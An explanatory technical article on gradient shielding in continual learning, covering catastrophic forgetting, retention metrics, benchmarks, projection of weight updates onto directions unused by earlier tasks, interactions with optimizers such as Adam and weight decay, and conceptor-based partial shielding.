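# Gradient shielding in continual learning: projecting weight updates away from directions used by earlier tasks

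## Why training on a new task damages an old one

Gradient shielding is a technique for training a neural network on successive tasks while preserving what it learned from earlier ones. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's answers fit a set of examples. If the network is then trained on different examples, it usually loses much of its skill on the old ones. Gradient shielding removes or shrinks the part of each weight change that would disturb earlier tasks and applies the rest.

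Gradient shielding is a technique in continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data that changes over time. Researchers usually divide training into stages called tasks, each with its own data that is no longer available once the stage ends. Privacy rules may forbid keeping the data, or there may be too much to store. Retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new, works but is expensive. Companies that keep their old data tend to do this at intervals, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

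### Catastrophic forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on an earlier task that results from training on later ones. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1 until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2. The score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, stood at 1% after ten, and reached zero by the fifteenth. People in comparable memory experiments forget gradually, so McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, as van de Ven and colleagues recount. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss as McCloskey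 and Cohen in networks that studied items in sequence and then had to recognize them. With more learning, those networks also failed to improve steadily at telling studied items from new ones, and sometimes got worse.

A network that loses an old task when trained on a new one can learn both if it trains on a mixture of their examples. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, this rules out limited capacity as the cause of the loss. Weights that serve both tasks exist, but training on the tasks in sequence moves the network away from them.

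### How one weight change reaches other inputs

The reason lies in the arithmetic of a single layer. A feedforward network passes data through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer receives a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, the layer input, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each of the $m$ results:

$$h = \sigma(Wx).$$

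The vector $h$ is then the input to the next layer. For the first layer, the input $x$ is the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image.

A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the network's final answer is. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and takes a short step the opposite way:

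$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W L,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Back-propagation is the procedure that computes the gradient. It runs an example forward through the network, compares the answer with the correct one, and works backwards with the chain rule. At each layer this produces an error vector $\delta$ with $m$ entries, one for each component of $Wx$, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in that component. For one example, the gradient of the weights is the outer product of this error and the layer input:

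$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top .$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i x_j$. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) derives the formula for a linear layer with squared error, where $\delta = Wx - y$ and $y$ is the correct output. The paper notes that other losses and nonlinear units change only how $\delta$ is computed. *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference Using Conceptor-Aided Backpropagation* (He and Jaeger, 2018) starts from the same fact.

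Every row of $\delta x^\top$ is a multiple of the layer input $x$, and the error $\delta$ sets the size and sign of that multiple. For a batch of examples, the gradient is an average of such products, so each row is a weighted sum of the inputs in the batch.

Now take an input $z$ from an earlier task. Before the step the layer computed $Wz$. After a step on the new example $x$ it computes

$$Wz - \eta\,(x^\top z)\,\delta .$$

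The disturbance is proportional to $x^\top z$, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two inputs. Pixel brightness is never negative, so this sum is positive for any two raw images that share at least one lit pixel. A step that corrects the response to a new image therefore also shifts the first layer's response to almost every old image. In joint training, old examples in the next batch would correct this shift, but sequential training includes none, so thousands of shifts accumulate.

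### Measuring what a network retains

To measure the damage, researchers keep a test set for each of the $T$ tasks and test the network on all of them after each stage of training. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined two summaries of this table that later work has adopted widely. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the very end:

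$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}.$$

Backward transfer is the mean change on each earlier task since the network learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

A negative BWT means forgetting. A positive one means that later training improved earlier tasks, which is possible but rare.

Neither ACC nor BWT is enough alone. van de Ven and colleagues imagine a network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second, and another that scores 100% and then 0%. Both have an ACC of 50%. If the first network had reached 100% on the first task before forgetting it, its BWT is −100 percentage points. The second network has a BWT of zero, which indicates no forgetting, but it has learned nothing new. A method that froze every weight after the first task would also have a BWT of zero. BWT therefore needs to be read alongside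 a measure of plasticity, the network's remaining ability to learn new tasks, such as the diagonal entries $R_{i,i}$.

Longer training on each task can make forgetting worse. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an unprotected network on twenty handwritten-digit tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, average accuracy after the last task (ACC) was 0.53, and the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network learned them (BWT) was −0.08. With five passes, ACC fell to 0.43 and BWT to −0.40.

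### Three test settings

A score also depends on what information the network receives at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, the network receives the identity of the task along with each test example. In domain-incremental learning, it does not receive the task identity but does not need to infer it, because the answers take the same form in every task. Class-incremental learning is harder because new classes arrive over time and the network must choose among all of them without receiving the task identity.

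They illustrated the settings on split MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides it into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). The table shows what the network must do in each setting, and how well the same kind of network does with ordinary sequential training and with joint training on all the data so far.

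| Setting | Question at test time | Sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of the two digits in this known pair? | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is the digit even or odd, pair unknown? | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9% | 97.9% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so 59.2% is not much better than chance. The 19.9% in the last row is roughly what a network would score if it recognized the final pair of digits and got the other eight wrong. Across the settings, the accuracy of sequential training falls from tolerable to useless, while that of joint training barely changes.

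Papers often describe the design of the output layer instead. A "multi-head" network has a separate output layer for each task and needs the task's identity to select the right one, while a "single-head" network uses one output layer for all tasks. The two sets of terms don't match exactly, since a single-head test can be either domain-incremental or class-incremental.

### The recurring benchmarks

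Permuted MNIST appears in nearly every study of shielding in small networks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how each task is made by applying one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image. All ten digits appear in every task. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so each scrambled version is as hard for it as the original, though it requires a different solution. The usual test is domain-incremental, meaning the network must identify the digit but not the permutation.

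Disjoint MNIST has two tasks, classifying the digits 0 to 4 and then the digits 5 to 9. After training on both, the network must sort the whole test set into ten classes, which makes this a class-incremental test. He and Jaeger used it together with permuted MNIST.

Split CIFAR-100 uses small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object instead of digits, and gives each task its own group of classes. It has several versions, and an accuracy means little without knowing which one was used. Saha and colleagues use ten tasks of ten classes, allow up to 200 passes through each task's data, and test with multiple heads. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use twenty tasks of five classes and show the network each example once. *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning* (2023) adds a version with five tasks of twenty classes.

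The benchmarks also differ in what changes between tasks. Permuted MNIST changes the inputs but keeps the labels, whereas split CIFAR-100 introduces new labels with broadly similar inputs. A method that relies on different tasks having different inputs should therefore work better on permuted MNIST. These benchmarks are small by current standards but remain in use. *Fishers for Free?* (2025), which tests a way to estimate how much each weight matters with less computation, treats permuted MNIST, split MNIST and split CIFAR-100 as standard.

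### Shielding among the other remedies

Replay is perhaps the most widely used remedy. It mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training data, which approximates joint training.

Another family of methods penalizes changes to important weights. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, training on a new task B after an old task A minimizes

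$$L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ its value after task A, $F_i$ an estimate of how much task A depends on it (the Fisher information), and $\lambda$ the overall strength of the penalty. The effect resembles a spring on each weight, stiffer where the weight matters more. The protection has a price: Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and found that it slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

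One can also reserve separate weights for each task. At the extreme, giving each task its own sub-network prevents forgetting entirely, but choosing the right sub-network requires knowing or inferring the current task. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) add in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* that tasks then have less opportunity to benefit from one another.

Hess and colleagues distinguish methods that change what training minimizes, such as replay and penalties, from methods like shielding, which leave the loss on the new task unchanged and alter the path the weights take to reduce it. Shielding also protects directions, which generally involve many weights at once, whereas EWC in its usual form assigns an importance to each weight separately.

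The name "gradient shielding" comes from He and Jaeger's 2017 technical report, *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors*, which describes a variant of back-propagation in which "gradients are shielded by conceptors against degradation of previously learned tasks". A conceptor is a matrix that describes which directions a set of activations occupies. The 2018 conference paper repeats the quoted wording almost unchanged. Most later authors use the terms gradient projection or orthogonal gradient projection, and Hess and colleagues group the conceptor method with that work.

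### Directions, projectors and the singular value decomposition

On a flat sheet of paper with an origin marked at its centre, a vector is an arrow from the origin to some point. A subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every rescaling of its members. The subspaces of interest on the sheet are straight lines through the origin. The orthogonal complement of such a line is the line through the origin at right angles to it. Any vector splits in exactly one way into a part along the first line and a part along its complement.

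A projector is the matrix that keeps one part and discards the other. If the subspace is the horizontal axis, its projector sends the vector $(3, 2)$ to $(3, 0)$, the shadow that the arrow casts on the axis under a light from directly overhead. Subtracting the shadow leaves $(0, 2)$, the part in the complement. In any number of dimensions, let the columns of a matrix $U$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. Then

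$$P = UU^\top$$

projects onto the subspace and $I - P$ projects onto its complement, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone. In shielding, the directions that earlier tasks use make up the protected subspace. The complement is the free subspace, in which new learning may take place.

Real activations rarely lie neatly on a line. They form a cloud, and someone has to decide which directions the cloud really uses. The singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks the candidates. It factors a matrix $A$, whose columns here are layer inputs, as

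$$A = U\Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values in order from largest to smallest, and each measures how strongly the data extend along the matching direction. $V$ records how the individual inputs combine these directions. Suppose a layer has seen three inputs, $(3,3)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(1,-1)$. The first two lie on the rising diagonal and the third on the falling diagonal. The SVD returns the rising diagonal first, with singular value $\sqrt{26}$, and the falling diagonal second, with $\sqrt{2}$. The squares of these values add up to 28, the total squared length of the three inputs, so the rising diagonal accounts for about 93% of that total.

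Protecting only the rising diagonal would leave one of the plane's two dimensions free for new tasks, but updates could still change the output for the input $(1,-1)$. Protecting both diagonals would prevent this but block all further learning, since together they span the plane. Soft projectors, such as conceptors, are a compromise. They multiply the component along each direction by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or removing it entirely.

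## When a weight update leaves earlier tasks unchanged

A layer multiplies its input by $W$. When training changes the weights to $W + \Delta W$, the product for an old input $z$ changes by exactly $\Delta W z$. The layer therefore responds to $z$ as before if

$$\Delta W z = 0 .$$

Each row of $\Delta W$ multiplies $z$ separately, so every row must be orthogonal to every input that the layer received on earlier tasks. In *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a training method on this rule, allowing weights to change only in directions orthogonal to all the inputs on which the network has already trained. Saha and colleagues call $\Delta W z$ the interference activation and use its spread over old examples to measure the damage at each layer.

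The condition involves no approximation. The weights enter $Wz$ linearly, so it holds for a large step as well as for a small one.

### From one layer to the whole network

Training changes all the layers of a deep network at once, and the input to a deep layer depends on the weights below it. In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved that the condition is still sufficient if every layer meets it.

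The first layer receives an image from an earlier task as its input, whatever the weights are. Multiplying the layer's projected weight update by this input gives zero, so the layer's output is the same after a training step as before it. The second layer therefore receives the same input as before, and its update also contributes nothing. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the network's final output for that image is unchanged. Because the next step starts from weights that give the same activations on old images, the argument holds for every step of training.

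An old image therefore produces the same inputs to deep layers as it did when its task ended, so an algorithm can compute each layer's protected subspace once, after the task, without needing the data again. But errors also carry over to later layers. If the first layer's output for an old image changes slightly, the second layer receives a vector that may lie partly outside its protected subspace.

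The algorithm does not have to store the activations. Let the columns of a matrix $Z$ be the $N$ old inputs to a layer, so that the condition reads $\Delta W Z = 0$. Wang and colleagues replace $Z$ by

$$C = \frac{1}{N} ZZ^\top ,$$

which they call the uncentred covariance. If $\Delta W C = 0$, then $\Delta W Z (\Delta W Z)^\top = 0$ as well. The diagonal of that product holds the squared lengths of the rows of $\Delta W Z$, so all those rows must be zero. Testing an update against $C$ is therefore equivalent to testing it against every old input. For a layer with $n$ inputs, $C$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns however many examples there were, and a weighted average adds each new task to it.

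### How a projector meets the condition

Let $P$ be the projector onto the protected subspace, which here is the span of all old inputs to the layer. Shielding replaces the gradient $G = \nabla_W L$ by $G(I-P)$ and takes the step

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G (I-P).$$

For any old input, $(I-P)z = 0$, so $\Delta W z = 0$.

This would work for any matrix $G$, but the form of the gradient shows what the network gives up. For one new example the gradient is $\delta x^\top$, the error times the current input, and the shielded gradient is

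$$\delta x^\top (I-P) = \delta\,\big((I-P)x\big)^\top .$$

Shielding keeps the error term in the gradient but replaces the input with its component orthogonal to the protected subspace, which contains the directions earlier tasks use. The gradient is unchanged if the new input is orthogonal to every old one, and zero if the new input lies entirely in the protected subspace.

A small enough step against the shielded gradient $G(I-P)$ still lowers the new task's loss, unless the shielded gradient is zero. This is because the inner product of $G$ with $G(I-P)$ equals the squared length of $G(I-P)$, which is positive whenever $G(I-P)$ is nonzero.

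The projector has to act on the input side of the weight matrix, which is the right side when the layer is written as $Y = WX$. Multiplying the gradient by the projector on the left would restrict which combinations of output units can change, but would not protect the outputs for old inputs. Papers put the projector on different sides because they store the weights differently. Cheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning*, write the layer as $Y = WX$ but put the projector on the left of the gradient, which gives the stated protection only if the weight matrix is transposed.

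In convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, the same condition applies to patches instead of whole inputs. Such a layer slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across an image, using the same weights at every position. The numbers under the kernel at one position form a patch vector $p$. With $c$ input channels and a kernel of $k \times k$ pixels, $p$ has $ck^2$ entries, and the layer's result at that position is the product of the weights with $p$. The gradient is a sum of patches, each multiplied by the error at its position. Saha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both show that an update orthogonal to every old patch leaves the layer's result unchanged at every position of every old image.

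A $4 \times 4$ kernel on a colour photograph gives patch vectors with 48 entries. A photograph of $32 \times 32$ pixels contains $29 \times 29 = 841$ such patches, so the patches from a single image can span all 48 dimensions. However, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so most patches lie close to a few directions. Practical methods protect those directions and leave the rest free.

### A worked example

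For example, a layer might have three inputs, one output, no nonlinearity, and weights $(2,0,0)$. The old task has one input, $(1,0,0)$, with correct output 2. The new task has the input $(1,1,0)$, with correct output 5.

The layer outputs 2 for the new input, so the error is $\delta = 2 - 5 = -3$ and the gradient of the squared-error loss is $(-3,-3,0)$. A plain step with learning rate 0.5 moves the weights to $(3.5, 1.5, 0)$. This corrects the new output to 5 but raises the old one to 3.5.

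The protected subspace is the first axis. Shielding deletes the first entry of the gradient and leaves $(0,-3,0)$.

| | Weights | Output for old input (should be 2) | Output for new input (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| One plain step | (3.5, 1.5, 0) | 3.5 | 5 |
| One shielded step | (2, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Two shielded steps | (2, 2.25, 0) | 2 | 4.25 |
| Limit of shielded steps | (2, 3, 0) | 2 | 5 |

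Joint training on both examples from the same start would also end at $(2,3,0)$. Shielding gets there without the old example but takes longer. A shielded step multiplies the error on the new input by

$$1 - \eta\,\lVert (I-P)x \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. The new input has a squared length of 2, of which shielding leaves 1. With $\eta = 0.5$ the factor is therefore one half, whereas the plain step removes the error at once. A learning rate of 1 would bring the shielded weights to $(2,3,0)$ in one step.

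After the second task, the protected subspace contains both inputs and therefore the first two axes, so a third task can change only the third weight.

### When the new input resembles an old one

Suppose the new input is $(1, 0.1, 0)$, again with correct output 5. The first weight has to stay at 2, so the second must grow to 30 to produce the remaining 3 from an input of 0.1. Learning is slow because $(I-P)x$ has a squared length of only 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step removes 0.5% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about 138 steps.

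A large weight also makes the layer sensitive to noise. An error of 0.05 in the second entry of an input changes the output by 1.5, compared with 0.15 when the weight was 3. The old task can suffer too. Suppose one of its test inputs was $(1, 0.05, 0)$, almost identical to the training input. After the new task the layer outputs 3.5 for it, the same value that the old training input gave after the plain step in the first example. In general,

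$$\lVert \Delta W z \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert \,\lVert (I-P) z\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta W$ can lengthen a vector. A small unprotected part of an old input is harmless only while the weight change stays moderate, and new inputs that closely resemble old ones call for large changes.

If the new input is $(1,0,0)$, now with correct output 5, shielding deletes the entire gradient and the layer learns nothing. No choice of weights would solve this, since the layer cannot output both 2 and 5 for the same input. Adding layers does not help, because an old image produces protected activations at every level. The network needs another signal to tell the two tasks apart. Zeng and colleagues added a module that rotates the input features according to the current context, and a single classifier then learned 40 attributes of the same set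 of faces, one after another.

Protection also extends to new inputs that are linear combinations of old ones. If the old inputs were $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the layer's response to $(1,1,0)$ is the sum of two fixed responses and is therefore fixed as well. In a deep network, the next layer can still learn a new response to $(1,1,0)$ if the nonlinear function moves the activations for that input outside the span of the old activations.

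### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers only inputs inside the protected subspace. Algorithms estimate that subspace from training examples, often a small sample of them. For example, *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) lists 125 images per task for the method of Saha and colleagues on split CIFAR-100. Test images can have components that are absent from the sample.

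Even with all the data, there may be no direction that the inputs of all earlier tasks leave unused, as *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023), a theoretical study of learning without forgetting, notes. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the directions with the smallest singular values of $C$ as approximately free. In an 18-layer image network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, they counted a direction as free if its singular value was at most 50 times the smallest. The singular values of these directions made up less than 5% of the total in every layer.

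How much the network forgets then depends on the cutoff. On ten-task split CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues raised the cutoff from 10 to 50 times the smallest singular value. The mean change in accuracy on earlier tasks (BWT) worsened from −1.6 to −2.98 percentage points, but average accuracy (ACC) rose from 73.77% to 75.03% because the looser guarantee gave the network more room to learn.

The algorithm also needs a signal that a task has ended, because it then adds the task's inputs to the protected subspace. If it added them after a single shielded step in the worked example, with the weights at $(2, 1.5, 0)$, later updates could not change the first two weights, and the output for the new input would stay at 3.5 instead of reaching 5. If it added them only after training had moved on to other data, the finished task would be unprotected in the meantime. When data drift gradually, there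 may be no good time to add them.

Most layers add a bias $b$ to the product $Wx$. Changing $b$ shifts the response to every input, including those from earlier tasks, and projecting the gradient of $W$ cannot prevent this. Saha and colleagues use networks without biases, and Cheng and colleagues state their guarantee for a frozen bias. Another option is to append a constant 1 to every input, which makes the bias one more weight, so the same projector applies to it.

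Batch normalization raises a similar difficulty. It subtracts a mean from each unit's activation, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a new task alters any of these numbers, images from earlier tasks produce different activations even when every weight matrix meets the condition. Saha and colleagues learn the normalization parameters on the first task and share them with all later ones. Wang and colleagues let them change but add an EWC penalty, which discourages changes but doesn't prevent them. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) restricts updates to directions where the existing weights have small singular values, but it trains embeddings and layer normalization with the ordinary optimizer, without this constraint.

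Whether the output layer needs projection depends on the test setting. If each task has its own head, an algorithm can train the current head without projection, as Saha and colleagues do, because no earlier task uses it. The old heads must stay frozen. A single head shared by all tasks needs the same projection as any other layer.

In class-incremental learning, accuracy on earlier tasks can fall even when the outputs for the old classes stay fixed. Suppose an old photograph of a cat scores 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". A later task adds the class "truck", and the new output unit gives the same photograph a score of 6. The network now classifies the photograph as "truck", although the old scores haven't changed. If projection also applies to the new unit's weights, its score for the photograph stays at its initial value, but training still never compares that score with the old ones on old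 images. Saha and colleagues report that a method using replay did better than theirs in this setting, and they expect some replay of old data to be unavoidable there.

### Why the projection has to come last

The condition applies to the weight change itself. In plain SGD the weight change is the gradient times a constant, so projecting one projects the other. Most modern optimizers transform the gradient further before applying it, and some of these transformations undo the projection.

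Momentum is safe as long as the protected subspace stays the same. It keeps a running sum of projected gradients, $M \leftarrow \mu M + G(I-P)$, and moves the weights along $M$. If $M$ starts at zero, every term in the sum lies in the free subspace, so the sum does too. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) gives this argument for its projected updates.

The protected subspace grows at a task boundary, so the momentum buffer from the previous task may contain components along newly protected directions. With $\mu = 0.9$, such a component shrinks by a tenth at each step, but over all later steps it still moves the weights by nine times its initial size, multiplied by the learning rate. Clearing the buffer at the boundary, or projecting it with the new projector, prevents this.

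Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, causes a more serious problem. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with a history of large gradients thus take relatively smaller steps.

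Suppose the protected direction is $(1,1)$ and the projected gradient is $(1,-1)$, which is orthogonal to it. If the second weight has had larger gradients in the past, Adam may divide the first entry by 1 and the second by 2, which gives $(1,-0.5)$. The inner product of this step with $(1,1)$ is 0.5, so it changes the old output. Projecting after Adam instead of before removes the component along $(1,1)$, which is $(0.25, 0.25)$, and leaves $(0.75,-0.75)$.

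The earlier example with weights $(2,0,0)$ does not show this because its protected subspace is a coordinate axis, and rescaling the entries of $(0,-3,0)$ leaves the first entry at zero. Real activations rarely line up with the axes.

*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* demonstrated the failure on Atari video games. An agent learned three games in succession, with ten million steps of play on each, using Adam on gradients that had already been projected. It forgot each game as it learned the next, and its total score was no better than that of an agent with no protection. The paper then projected Adam's output instead, and in a longer run of six games the agent largely kept its earlier skills. Wang and colleagues had used the same order two years earlier, computing Adam's update from the ordinary gradient and then projecting it.

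Applying Adam before the projection protects the old tasks, but the resulting step may not lower the new task's loss. The proof that a shielded step lowers this loss assumed that the projected vector was the gradient, and Adam's update can point in a different direction. If the gradient is $(3,1)$, with $(1,1)$ still protected, and Adam turns it into $(0.6,1)$, projection leaves $(-0.2,0.2)$. The weights then move along $(0.2,-0.2)$, which raises the new loss because this movement has a positive inner product with the gradient. Wang and colleagues prove only that the projected update never points against Adam's original update. Training losses did fall in their experiments, so such steps were evidently too rare to prevent learning.

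Adam also distorts partial protection, in which a method shrinks the gradient along a protected direction instead of deleting it. If the method halves the gradient along a direction that coincides with a single weight, $m$ halves and $v$ falls to a quarter. $\sqrt{v}$ therefore halves too, and the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ is the same as it would have been without protection. In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) predicted that halving the gradient would double the effective learning rate in the protected directions. They measured a factor of 2.14 in a language model with 256 million parameters.

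They fix this by computing $m$ from the shrunken gradient and $v$ from the original one. On a sequence of eight text domains, this reduced their measure of forgetting from 11.0 to 9.1, compared with 12.6 when no protection was used. Under SGD with momentum, which has no denominator to distort, the corresponding change reduced forgetting less, from 11.8 to 10.9.

The same remedy failed on its own when successive domains overlapped strongly. At a fixed strength, it produced more forgetting (14.1) than no protection (13.2). It reduced forgetting, to 9.4, only when combined with a rule that adjusted its strength to the overlap. It also still applies Adam's division last, so it does not meet the exact condition. Hu and colleagues classify Wang and colleagues' method as one that passes projected gradients into Adam, but the original method projects Adam's output. Their poor results for it are therefore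 weak evidence of how well the original order works.

*Towards Continual Learning* compares three ways to combine Adam with a projector. The first projects the gradient before passing it to Adam, but Adam's step can still move the weights in protected directions. The second corrects this by also projecting the total weight change since the task began after each step, but Adam still computes its step sizes from projected gradients, so they are wrongly scaled. The paper's preferred method gives Adam the full gradient and projects the step it proposes. Adam's momentum buffer can then contain components in protected directions, but the final projection removes them from the step.

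Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by changing coordinates. They express the gradient as components along a set of free directions, run Adam on those components, and convert the result back into a weight change. Adam can rescale the components by any amounts, because every combination of free directions is also free.

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, is compatible with projection on the input side. It replaces the momentum matrix $M$ with an approximately orthogonal one through repeated multiplication, using a formula given in *NorMuon* (2025). Every term in the formula has the form $M$, $MM^\top M$ or $MM^\top MM^\top M$. Each ends in $M$, so if the rows of $M$ lie in the free subspace, the rows of the result do too. *Muon-OGD* (2026) builds the protection into the optimization problem that Muon solves at each step.

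### Weight decay

Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step to discourage large ones. In ordinary training, the loss gradient counteracts this shrinkage wherever a weight is useful. Shielding removes the new task's gradient along protected directions, so nothing opposes the decay there. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.1%, the response to an old input falls to 37% of its value after a thousand steps, so the old output in the worked example would drop from 2 to about 0.74. *Learning to Forget* (2026) treats weight decay as a deliberate way to forget and learns a separate decay rate for each weight.

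The usual implementation makes this easy to overlook. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, adds the decay separately from the gradient, as the formula in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) shows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right).$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. Projecting the gradient does not affect the decay term $\lambda\theta$. Projecting Adam's output does not affect it either, unless the program adds the decay first and projects the sum.

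Recent work still projects the gradient before passing it to the optimizer. In *Beyond Retention*, Meng (2026) removes protected directions from the gradient, passes the result to AdamW, and describes the outcome as a structural safety guarantee. Meng trained a language model on four tasks in turn. At the end, accuracy on the third task, writing Python code, was 10.57% with protection and 10.50% without. On the first task, judging an author's stance, it was 61% with protection and 63% without. Protection therefore gave almost no benefit on these two tasks. The experiment does not establish that the optimizer is the cause, since Meng also protects gradient directions estimated from a few stored examples instead of directions taken from the layer inputs. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* also projects before AdamW, but claims only that its method suppresses the main leakage into old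 directions and leaves a residue from the optimizer. It reports that the method stays effective with weight decay switched on.

Building the constraint into the weights themselves makes the order of operations irrelevant. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) takes this route in place of gradient projection. In its simplest form, one writes

$$W = W_{\text{old}} + AQ^\top ,$$

where the columns of $Q$ span the free subspace, and trains only $A$. For every old input $Q^\top z = 0$, so the old response is $W_{\text{old}}z$ whatever $A$ becomes. Adam can rescale $A$ and weight decay can shrink it without any effect on earlier tasks.

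## Partial shielding with conceptors and recursive least squares

A projector that either keeps or removes each direction needs a cutoff between used and free directions. The right cutoff is seldom obvious, because activity in a layer's inputs usually falls off gradually from the strongest direction to the weakest. Two early methods avoid the cutoff: conceptor-aided backprop (CAB), from He and Jaeger, and orthogonal weights modification (OWM), from Zeng and colleagues. Both shrink the gradient along each direction by a factor that depends on how strongly earlier tasks used that direction. The formula for this factor is the same in both methods, although CAB grew out of work on recurrent networks and OWM out of signal processing.

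### Conceptors

Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 for recurrent networks, whose units feed activity back to one another. Conceptors let one network store several patterns that unfold over time, loaded one after another. Xu He and Jaeger then adapted conceptors to feedforward networks.

A conceptor summarizes a cloud of layer inputs $x$ through their correlation matrix

$$R = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top],$$

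where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. Wang and colleagues use the same matrix under the name of uncentred covariance. The conceptor $C$ is the matrix that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - Cx\rVert^2 + a^{-2}\lVert C\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert C\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $C$. The first term is small when $C$ reproduces the inputs, and the second is small when $C$ is close to zero. The aperture $a$ sets the balance between them.

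The problem splits into one small problem for each main direction of $R$. Let $q$ be the mean square activity along such a direction, and let $C$ multiply that component by $s$. The direction then contributes $(1-s)^2 q + s^2/a^2$ to the total, which is smallest at

$$s = \frac{q}{q + a^{-2}} .$$

In matrix form, the solution for all directions together is

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1} .$$

The numbers $s$ are the singular values of $C$. They are close to but below 1 for strongly used directions, one half where $q = 1/a^2$, and zero where there is no activity. The earlier example with inputs $(3,3)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(1,-1)$ has a mean square activity of 8.67 along the rising diagonal and 0.67 along the falling one. With an aperture of 1, the conceptor keeps 90% of a component along the rising diagonal and 40% of one along the falling diagonal.

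The effect of a given aperture depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every input by ten raises each $q$ a hundredfold, which has the same effect on $C$ as making the aperture ten times as large. He and Jaeger chose the aperture by trial and error, and preferred to check it on held-out data. Jaeger had earlier proposed ways to calculate a good value for recurrent networks, but He and Jaeger left open whether these methods also work for feedforward networks.

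Conceptors also have counterparts of the logical operations NOT and OR:

$$\neg C = I - C, \qquad C_1 \vee C_2 = (R_1 + R_2)(R_1 + R_2 + a^{-2}I)^{-1} .$$

NOT turns a description of the used space into a description of the free space. OR merges the spaces of two tasks by adding their correlation matrices. An algorithm does not need to store those matrices separately, because it can recover $R = a^{-2}C(I-C)^{-1}$ from the conceptor. It can therefore merge each new task into one running conceptor without going back to old data. (He and Jaeger also define AND, but CAB does not use it.)

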